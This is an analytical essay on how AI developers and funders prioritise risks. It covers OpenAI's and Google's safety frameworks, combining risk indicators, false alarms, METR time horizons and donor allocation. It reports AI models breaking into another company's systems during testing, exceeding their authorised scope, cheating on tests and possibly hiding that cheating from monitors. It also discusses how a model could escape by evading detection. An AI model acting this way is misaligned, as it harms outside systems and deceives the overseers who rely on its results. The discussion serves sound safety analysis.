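OpenAI now has two lists of risks, one of its own and one for regulators in the EU and California. In the regulatory document, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. This threshold is far lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

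| Risk | OpenAI's own list | OpenAI's list for regulators | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Specified |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Research continues | Specified |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers | Specified |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Partly covered by research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Specified |
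| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | Exploratory, no tiers listed | Specified |

Regulation has put manipulation back on a list of risks, but OpenAI still has no settled way to measure it. It believes that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. That seems reasonable for propaganda campaigns, where the harm depends on who runs them and how many people see them, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code. For the four specified risks, European Commission rules require measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, and they allow other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation.

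Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which reached version 3 in February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports and on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's list of planned improvements. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that Anthropic judged it had not reached the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. The threshold decision alone would not show a reader how much the model could already do.

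What a company does after a warning may depend on its competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic, in version 3 of its safety policy, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to announce the change, remain more careful than the rival, and conclude that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

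### Three ways to combine indicators

Suppose a company monitors three indicators and divides each reading by its threshold, so that a score of 1 means the model has reached that threshold. The company could act if the highest score reaches 1, if the lowest does (meaning all three have), or if the average does. The table applies these rules to three invented models.

| Model | Readings | Highest | Lowest | Average |
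|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model A has crossed a threshold, but only the any-one rule triggers a warning. Model B is 5% short of a threshold, but its average makes it look less than halfway to one. Averaging works badly here because weak biology skills don't make a model that is skilled at hacking any safer.

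None of the three rules gives a warning for Model C, not even the any-one rule. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the dangers combine. If they are separate, three tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. Suppose each has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and the company accepts up to 5% for any single risk. All three pass, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11.5%. The company would notice the problem if it also set a 10% limit on the total.

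The EU Code requires signatories to show that each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and later improvements in the model. They may develop, release or use the model only if it meets these conditions. Calculating the overall risk is the hard part, and the Code lets signatories decide how to do it.

Model C could also be dangerous because its abilities work together. Escaping from a company's computers might require hacking, long-range autonomy and evading detection. A model that is fairly good at all three might succeed where an outstanding hacker that can't plan would fail. OpenAI similarly warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken its ability to track every other risk. Testing each ability separately is a poor way to detect this danger, and a task that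 requires all of them at once would be a better test.

Waiting until all the readings reach 1 makes sense only when the harm requires every condition. A model can't escape on its own unless it is both able and inclined to, so a perfectly obedient model with high cyber ability would not escape. But a criminal could still use that model to attack a hospital. The rule also requires confidence in every reading, and tests of a model's inclinations are probably less reliable than tests of its abilities.

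If a company releases a model only when it passes all its safety tests, failing any one test stops the release. A policy that requires a model to pass "all" tests therefore uses an "any" rule for warnings.

### Warnings before the threshold

An earlier warning level would be an improvement. The company could start preparing if any reading reaches 0.9 or the average reaches 0.7. Model B would trigger a warning because of its highest reading, and model C because of its average.

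The constant-elasticity formula used earlier for safeguards can do the same job with one number. With equal weights, the result moves from the average towards the highest reading as ρ rises above 1. At ρ = 4, for example, model B scores:

((0.95⁴ + 0.20⁴ + 0.20⁴) ÷ 3)^(1/4) = 0.72

Model C scores 0.80, so a warning level of 0.7 would detect both. However, the 4 and the 0.7 were chosen to make the example work. A real company would need evidence about how its risks combine. Two simple rules are also easier for outsiders to check.

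Dividing a reading by its threshold also doesn't show how much time is left. If readings doubled every four months, one at 0.95 would reach the threshold in about nine days, one at 0.80 in about 39 days, and one at 0.20 in about nine months. A company that needs three months to build safeguards should already be building them for models B and C. Signatories to the EU Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

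### The price of many alarms

Adding indicators makes it less likely that a company will miss a danger, but it also produces more false alarms. If ten independent indicators each give a false alarm 5% of the time, a company using the any-one rule would get at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

An organisation could reduce false alarms by making every indicator less sensitive. For the overall rate of false alarms to fall to 5%, each of the ten indicators could give one only about 0.5% of the time, which would usually mean reacting later to real dangers. The organisation could also require two alarms before acting. The table shows what would happen if only one of the ten indicators could detect a particular danger, and did so 90% of the time.

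| Rule | Acts when there is no danger | Acts when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 40% | 94% |
| At least two alarms | 9% | 34% |
| All ten alarms | Almost never | Almost never |

Requiring two alarms would make the company miss the danger about two-thirds of the time. When it did act, the second alarm would usually be a false one. Requiring two makes more sense if most dangers show up on several indicators, as they might if all the indicators tracked a model's general ability.

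Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because they often use the same model, tools and staff. If all ten always gave false alarms together, the overall false-alarm rate would be only 5%, but the company would in effect have one indicator instead of ten.

A better solution is to investigate after any single alarm and take drastic action only if the investigation confirms the danger. If the investigation clears 90% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real dangers, the company would take drastic action needlessly only 4% of the time, and would still take it in 89% of cases where the danger was real. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives follow this pattern.

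A drastic response can take a lot of time and computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced constant monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a company responds this way to a few false alarms, its staff may start looking for reasons to ignore the next alarm.

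### How a single indicator can fail

The best-known indicator of AI progress is probably the time horizon, devised by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives a model many tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. If the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours, its time horizon is two hours.

In 2026 the best models reached the limit of METR's tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, and needs enough tasks that the model fails to do so. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the tests can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An indicator like this is least informative for the most capable models, where developers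 need it most.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. A model may pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test, for instance by finding the expected answer and copying it. Its time horizon is higher if the tester counts this as a success rather than a failure. One model's value in 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. That is a difference of about 24 times, or more than four and a half doublings, which would be about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

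Each way of scoring has some justification. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some ingenuity and disregarded what the tester wanted. A company with a threshold of 40 hours would get opposite answers from the same test results, depending on the scoring method. It would learn more by recording the model's honest performance and how often it cheated as separate indicators, because frequent cheating is a warning about alignment at any time horizon.

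An error in one indicator can do more damage if other protections depend on that indicator. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reports. The underestimate therefore left the model without the system most likely to reveal the mistake. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at or above a certain level of ability, but this helps only if the company judges each model's ability correctly. Monitoring every model would avoid this problem but cost more.

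### Two decisions about Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made decisions about two closely related models for different reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began releasing the model two days later, but restricted access to its full cyber abilities. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests.

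Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

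A cyber indicator alone would probably not have led OpenAI to release one model and hold back the other. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, the indicator would have given the same reading for both. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were meant to stop people from misusing it, and they would have done much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user.

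A test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope would have revealed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and might have shown something worrying about GPT-6 Astra. But it couldn't have measured how much damage a criminal could do by giving the model explicit permission to attack.

A measure of general ability might have been high for both models, giving OpenAI reason to be careful with each, but it would not have shown which precautions to take. GPT-6 Astra needed limits on who could use its cyber abilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra needed better alignment. Averaging the cyber and alignment readings would have been worse, because good behaviour in tests could have offset a dangerous level of cyber ability.

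The any-one rule would have led to action in both cases, as long as alignment was one of the indicators. The *Preparedness Framework* lists alignment among the safeguards that a dangerous model needs, not as a tracked category with High and Critical thresholds. The cyber threshold therefore partly determines how much evidence of good alignment OpenAI should demand. This is sensible because a disobedient model is much more dangerous if it can break into banks than if it can barely write a program.

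OpenAI mentioned the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in its November statement but gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model did, what score would have been good enough, or whether other tests also contributed.

### OpenAI's rewrite and its proposed limits

When OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, after Astra had come close to that level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes in safety practice to Astra's cyber abilities and the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still relied on the Critical threshold, in wording close to the 2025 text. OpenAI had clearly defined the danger long before it needed to, but it seems to have decided much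 of its response after it already had the model.

By November OpenAI was relying less on any single protection. It now assesses a model and its safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. At each stage it judges whether the protections together are sufficient, given the model's abilities and access. During research, when it knows least about a model's alignment, it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the system. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

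On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for industry-wide limits. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of ability.

This requires a measure of ability. According to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, and suggests combining it with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

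perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gave the words in a two-word text probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, their geometric mean would be 25% and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

One advantage of perplexity over the time horizon is that models can't run out of tasks in the same way. But developers can compare two models fairly only if they use text that neither model was trained on and divide it into words the same way for both. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model will obey instructions, so two models with identical scores could differ as much as the two Astras seem to have.

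OpenAI's proposal partly deals with this by adding a separate condition. РБК-Україна reports that, to pass the first level, developers would have to prove they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, monitors can detect cheating more easily when the model writes down its plan to cheat.

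Monitorability affects how informative every other alignment test is. Suppose a monitor finds cheating in 2% of a model's tasks. The true rate is about 2% if the monitor detects nearly all cheating, but about 20% if it detects only one case in ten. A company that saw the recorded rate fall from 4% to 2% after a round of training would therefore need to check whether the model was cheating less or hiding it better.

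## What each approach neglects

An organisation's priorities determine which risks it stops learning about. Under the single-constraint approach, staff move off the other risks, and tests of those risks lapse. Under the multi-factor approach, every risk stays on the list, but effort drifts towards those that are easy to measure.

### Why a wrong choice of constraint can last

Suppose a foundation can work on either AI-assisted fraud or AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could prevent £50 million of harm a year by working on fraud or £80 million by working on cyberattacks, but its first estimates are £60 million and £40 million. It chooses fraud and hires fraud specialists. Within a year, the specialists correct the fraud estimate to £50 million. Nobody has studied cyberattacks, so that estimate is still £40 million and fraud still looks like the better choice.

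If the true figure for fraud had been £30 million, the same research would have led the foundation to switch. Concentrating on one risk tends to correct an overestimate of that risk but leaves an underestimate of a rejected risk uncorrected, so the foundation could follow its own evidence every year and never discover the underestimate.

The foundation can still learn from other organisations' research and from news of disasters. But it may have nobody left who can interpret the research, and learning from a disaster means suffering the damage first, as the Dominican government did with its banks.

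### How measurement attracts effort

Scoring or monitoring many risks keeps all of them in view, but it can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about how employers should pay people who do several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity.

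A team at an AI company might have two tasks. One is to test models for hacking ability, which the manager can measure by counting successful attacks. The other is to study how a leader could use AI to seize power, which has no good measure. The staff are willing to work 40 hours a week and don't mind how they divide the time. The manager offers no bonus and asks for 20 hours on each task, and they agree.

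The manager then offers a small bonus for each successful attack. The staff now work 44 hours, 10% more than before, and spend all of them on hacking tests, because an hour of testing is no harder than an hour on the other task and pays more. If the value of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, the total value falls by about a quarter, from √20 + √20 = 8.9 to √44 = 6.6.

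The tasks usually compete less completely than this. For two tasks of which only the first is measurable, Holmström and Milgrom's best bonus, in simplified notation, is:

bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ and B₂ are what another hour on each task is worth to the employer, and d is how many hours the second task loses when the first gains one. In the denominator, r is how much the worker dislikes uncertain pay, σ² is how much luck affects the measure, and k is how quickly extra hours on the first task become a burden.

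Suppose luck plays no part, so the denominator equals 1. An hour of hacking tests is worth £100 and an hour of the other task is worth £150. If each extra hour of tests displaces half an hour of the other task, the bonus should be 100 − 75, or £25 an hour. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the bonus is −£20, so the manager should discourage extra testing. When luck does play a part, the bonus is closer to zero. Accurate measurement therefore doesn't justify a large reward for a task if the reward displaces valuable work.

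Promotions, publications and renewed grants can have the same effect as a bonus per test, which few safety teams receive. The model probably overstates the problem for people who care a great deal about preventing harm, because they have their own reason to keep doing the unmeasured work. The problem can also occur in a single-constraint organisation, which can shift its effort towards the measurable parts of its chosen risk. The multi-factor approach is more exposed to this problem because it needs a number for every risk to compare them.

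OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, so a severe risk without a good test has no threshold. OpenAI partly makes up for this with its research categories, where it promises to work on threat models and better tests and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. But it starts looking for a way to measure a risk only after adding that risk to these categories.

### Goodhart's law

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the measure stays accurate and the other work suffers. A measure can also become less accurate. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments try to use them for control. People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

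Suppose a company judges its safety team by how many of 1,000 harmful test requests a model refuses. At first, the model refuses 80% of them and 80% of harmful requests it has never seen. The team then trains the model on requests very similar to those in the test. The test score rises 19 points to 99%, but the refusal rate on new requests rises only 2 points to 82%, so the score overstates the model's progress. Testing the model on fresh requests would reveal this, but people would have to keep writing them.

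The two problems can occur together. The team in this example would neglect whatever the company doesn't score and also learn less from what it does score.

### What long lists do to attention

Many tasks have a minimum size. If a useful test programme needs three people, a company with 12 safety staff can run four programmes. Dividing the staff equally among 24 risks would assign half a person to each, so no risk would get a working programme.

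A long list of risks also limits how closely anyone can examine each one. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues used a single category for cyberattacks and weapons, which includes both countries building autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, although these call for very different defences. They kept such threats together because dividing them further would have demanded too much of the experts. Perhaps for similar reasons, they asked about each actor's overall responsibility without distinguishing who could act from who should act.

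### Problems that leaders can't see

An organisation can neglect a risk because its leaders don't understand it. Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a widely discussed post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should change what safety researchers work on. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow an AI's release while the problem is unsolved. They may allow the release despite an illegible problem, which is obscure or falls in a common blind spot.

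Suppose leaders won't release a superintelligence until researchers solve a legible problem, which will take until 2032. Researchers will solve a separate, illegible problem in 2031, before the release. If a funder pays to solve the legible problem by 2030, the leaders will release the system that year with the illegible problem still open, so the extra research will have made the world more dangerous.

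Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. This work may also be neglected, since what confuses leaders often confuses researchers and funders too. Dai's later list of examples, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the possibility that AI will make very large organisations so good at coordinating that they accumulate ever more resources and power.

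If Dai is right, both approaches to setting priorities are likely to neglect poorly understood risks. A search for the binding constraint will probably start with problems that people already recognise. In a scoring exercise, the panel can't sensibly score a risk it doesn't understand, and may never include it.

The argument depends on leaders waiting to release their system until the legible problem is solved. Several readers doubted this, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If the leaders in the example would release their system in 2030 whatever happened, solving the legible problem by then would remove one danger without hastening the release.

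Events in 2026 support each side a little. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it exceeded its authority in tests. Axios reported that in August a significant number of research workloads related to Astra and cybersecurity were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Both delays were caused by legible problems. But OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, after it reached the Critical cyber threshold. Leaders seem willing to delay work to address some problems, though perhaps not for as long as a difficult illegible problem would need.

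Dai also considers a reply associated with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that some legible problems may need to be solved before illegible ones can be. For example, aligning today's models could give researchers the skills they need to align much more capable ones. Dai answers that there may be even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. That is possible, but it is hard to plan a research programme around problems that almost nobody can describe.

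After reading the post, one reader cared slightly less about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which is questionable. Someone could use an existing model to make a weapon, so defences against such weapons may save lives long before superintelligence is built, even if they also remove one reason to delay building it.

### What developers set thresholds for

Developers' safety frameworks show which risks they have promised to act on. The table compares those of OpenAI and Google with the five risks that Saeri's experts considered most severe. The OpenAI column combines the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* with the company's document for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. The Google column uses *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the version published in April 2026.

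| Risk area | OpenAI | Google | What has no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI self-improvement, loss of control, biology, chemistry and cyber | AI research and misalignment, manipulation, weapons and cyber | Skill in political strategy |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks | Autonomous weapons |
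| Competitive dynamics | None | None | The whole risk |
| Power concentration | None | None | The whole risk |
| False information | None | None, though manipulation is related | The whole risk |

Three of the five risk categories have no threshold at either company. Google comes closest to having one for false information. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The experts' category covers AI that misleads people by accident. A chatbot that confidently told millions of people the wrong dose of a medicine would fall under the experts' category but not Google's definition.

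The gaps arise because the frameworks define risks by what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such policies and similarly describes their thresholds as levels at which specific AI capabilities would pose a severe risk. A race between companies isn't a capability of any model, so no test of GPT-6 Astra could measure how much pressure OpenAI faces from rivals to release it early. OpenAI's framework does include competition, but as a reason the company might relax its safeguards.

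Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. That may be true of the capabilities it covers, but it can't be true of the experts' whole list, in which power concentration is about as severe as cyberattacks and weapons.

The gap also looks likely to last. The experts still thought five risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations, and neither company has a threshold for three of them: power concentration, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. One expert called power concentration "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it.

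A company can work to reduce a risk without setting a threshold for it. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce false answers, for example, since customers dislike them. But without a threshold, the company hasn't named a level of danger at which it would act even if acting cost it money.

### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

A company may leave a risk out after careful thought. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah, Irpan and colleagues define AGI as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think it could plausibly arrive by 2030. They identify four kinds of risk and work on two.

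| Kind of risk | What happens | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes the AI do harm that its developer didn't intend. | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure. | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong. | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it. | An AI running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance. | No |
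| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AIs do harm together, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. | Companies race each other and cut corners. | No |

They leave out the risk of mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should work against it. Testing and similar practices already make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and when the risk is a mistake, nobody is trying to defeat the precautions. They still suggest improving the AI, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and introducing it in stages.

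Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for a different reason. Each one often needs its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They do not claim that structural risks are small. They point out that some of their technical work would help, because a government can regulate AI more easily if developers know how to make models follow an imprecise rule.

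Both reasons are sensible for one laboratory, but the risks they exclude closely match the gaps in the table. Competitive dynamics is a structural risk, and AI that misleads people by accident falls under mistakes. If other laboratories reason the same way, none of them will cover these risks.

The definitions can also leave out power concentration. Suppose the head of an AI company uses its models to seize control of a country. This isn't misuse or misalignment, because the developer intends the harm. It isn't structural either, since stopping one person would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four kinds don't cover everything, but this omission matters more than most because the person causing the harm is also in charge of the safety plan.

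The paper also postpones work on new risks from superintelligence, which are MIRI's main concern. Shah and colleagues justify this by assuming that AI will not make large, sudden jumps in ability without similarly large increases in computing power and research. This would let them prepare for the next few generations of models and extend the plan later. If the assumption is wrong, the postponed work may come too late.

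### How a broad survey lost one of its risks

A survey that covers every risk on a list may still give little useful information about some of them. Saeri and colleagues asked about all 24 risks in MIT's repository, including the mistreatment of AI systems that may be sentient. But their severity scale, taken mainly from other frameworks, had ten areas of harm, and none included harm to AI systems.

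The experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI where appropriate. They found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk mattered. The rest of the survey had the same problem. All seven types of actor and all 14 sectors were human institutions or roles, so experts could not record that an AI was vulnerable. When asked about responsibility, some experts thought about harm to AI systems and others about harm to people.

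Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility, published its ratings separately, and warned readers not to treat the low scores as evidence that the risk is unimportant. They think the survey probably undercounts harm to animals too.

They caught the problem because they also asked people to explain their answers. A company that collected only the numbers would have ranked AI welfare near the bottom and had no reason to doubt that ranking. An organisation that worked only on misalignment would never have asked about AI welfare, but it would at least have known that it had no answer.

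Saeri and colleagues note that experts could probably picture a security disaster reaching the scale's thresholds more easily than gradual social change doing so. If so, the survey may give too much weight to cyberattacks and too little to the accumulative harms that Kasirzadeh describes, even though it covered both.

### Where the money and papers go

Spending figures would be a better guide to neglect than lists of categories, but totals often combine several risks. For example, Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding doesn't show how much went to misalignment, power concentration or competition between developers, so a funder can't use it to tell which is underfunded.

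Publications give a rough idea of where attention goes, and few of the frameworks in MIT's repository mention multi-agent risks or AI welfare. But MIT counted frameworks that mention a risk, not research that reduces it. Expertise is also uneven, and nearly five times as many of Saeri's experts were qualified to assess lack of transparency as were qualified to assess environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who study AI, though, so they may have missed environmental scientists.

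Even with better data, analysts would have to decide how to count research that could help against both misalignment and coups, such as work on finding hidden goals in models. If they counted it only under misalignment, power concentration would look more neglected than it is, and if they counted it under both, the totals would exceed the actual amount of research.

### When an omission is sensible

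An organisation may not need to cover a risk that another specialises in, just as a hospital doesn't need its own fire brigade if the city has a good one. Holmström and Milgrom's model also supports dividing the work. They recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, so that strong rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. On this reasoning, a laboratory could run the hacking tests while a university studied power grabs.

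Developers may also be the wrong people to deal with some risks. A company that set its own threshold for how much power it could safely hold would have a conflict of interest. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on individual models can't resolve the market pressures behind several of the most persistent risks. They assign those risks to competition policy, labour protection and other forms of governance.

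The experts were less willing to excuse developers altogether. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores. These two groups could provide two layers of protection, but Saeri and colleagues warn that both could weaken at once. Intense competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules. The two layers would then share a cause of failure, like the safeguards that Dung and Mai studied.

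Sharing responsibility also creates the danger that each organisation will assume another is doing the work. To an outsider, this can look exactly like a sensible division of labour.

### How to tell whether anyone covers a risk

A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the same questions about each risk:

- Does a particular organisation accept responsibility for it, or does each one point to another?
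- Does anyone spend money on it and measure whether it is growing?
- Can the people who measure it make someone act?
- Do their incentives favour reducing it?

If the answer to every question is no, the risk is almost certainly not covered, and even a single no shows where to look. The answers seem to differ considerably among the three risks without thresholds.

False information probably gets the most attention. Newspapers, consumer regulators and developers all have reasons to find and correct errors, although perhaps none of them tracks the overall effect on what people believe.

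Researchers study power concentration, but the EU's Code of Practice leaves each company to decide whether its own models pose this risk. A government could overrule the company, but that check fails when the government itself is gaining too much power. The answer to the second question is therefore a partial yes, and the answer to the third is in serious doubt.

Competitive dynamics looks like the clearest gap. The institutions closest to this risk are competition authorities, which watch the industry and have large staffs and legal powers. But their usual job is to keep companies competing, and doing it well could make the risk worse. If two laboratories agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons, an authority might investigate them for running a cartel.

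These judgments rest on public information, which can mislead. An intelligence agency might be watching for AI-assisted coups in secret, for example. Organisations could reduce the doubt by publishing which risks they leave to others and whom they expect to handle them. If a laboratory left the race between developers to governments, and no government listed it among the risks it handles, readers could find the gap by comparing the lists.

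## Dividing effort between the largest problem and the rest

How many AI risks an organisation should work on depends largely on its budget. Someone with £1,000 to give should normally choose one, while a foundation with £100 million should usually fund several, even if they agree about which risks matter most.

### One cause for a small donor

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued in a magazine column, *Giving your all*, that donors who care only about the people they help should give everything to the cause they consider worthiest. A donor might plan to give $100 to CARE, an aid charity, today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If they heard that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE, they would probably still start with CARE. Their own $100 achieves no more than the stranger's, so it gives them no better reason to move on to the cancer charity.

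Giving everything to one cause makes sense only if the gift is too small to change marginal values much. A donor would have to be extremely wealthy and extremely generous to turn the world's most important cause into the second most important (Econlib, 2008). Suppose the next pound prevents £6 of harm if spent on misalignment, £3 if spent on engineered pandemics and £1 if spent on fraud. A gift of £1,000 to misalignment might lower that £6 to £5.9994, so the donor's last pound would still do almost twice as much good there as anywhere else.

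*The one charity theorem*, a short informal proof, makes the same point with calculus. For small gifts x₁, x₂ and so on, the total benefit is approximately:

u ≈ u₀ + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …

Here u₀ is the benefit without the gifts, and each m is the marginal value of money given to one cause. Moving a pound to the cause with the largest m always raises the total benefit, so the donor should give all the money to that cause.

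Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* compares two lottery tickets, one with a 60% chance of winning and one with a 50% chance. If the prizes are equal, every pound is better spent on the first, even though it may lose. Snowden (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in *Should we give to more than one charity?* Donors may feel that they should spread their money, as investors do to avoid ruin. Snowden accepts that people may treat risks to themselves differently, but thinks they should maximise expected welfare when they choose on behalf of others.

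There are exceptions. If two small projects each need exactly £500 to go ahead, a donor with £1,000 should fund both. But donors rarely know how much other people will give, so a gift usually just makes a project slightly more likely to reach its target, and the original argument still applies.

### How a larger budget spreads out

A large funder does change marginal values. Suppose £10 million has already gone to each of the three problems, and that further spending brings these benefits:

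- misalignment: 6·ln(1+x)
- engineered pandemics: 3·ln(1+y)
- fraud: 1·ln(1+z)

Spending and benefits are in units of £10 million, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. The marginal values are 6/(1+x), 3/(1+y) and 1/(1+z), so the first pounds are worth £6, £3 and £1, as before.

A funder with a budget of 1 should spend it all on misalignment. Once that money is spent, the marginal value of funding misalignment work has fallen from 6 to 3, the same as for the first pound spent on pandemics. Any further money should go to both.

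With a budget of 10, the funder should divide it so that all three marginal values are equal. If that common value is m, then 1+x = 6/m, 1+y = 3/m and 1+z = 1/m. The left sides add up to 13 and the right sides to 10/m, so m is about 0.77. This gives 6.8 for misalignment, 2.9 for pandemics and 0.3 for fraud.

| Budget | Misalignment | Pandemics | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
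| 10 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 60.8 | 29.9 | 9.3 |

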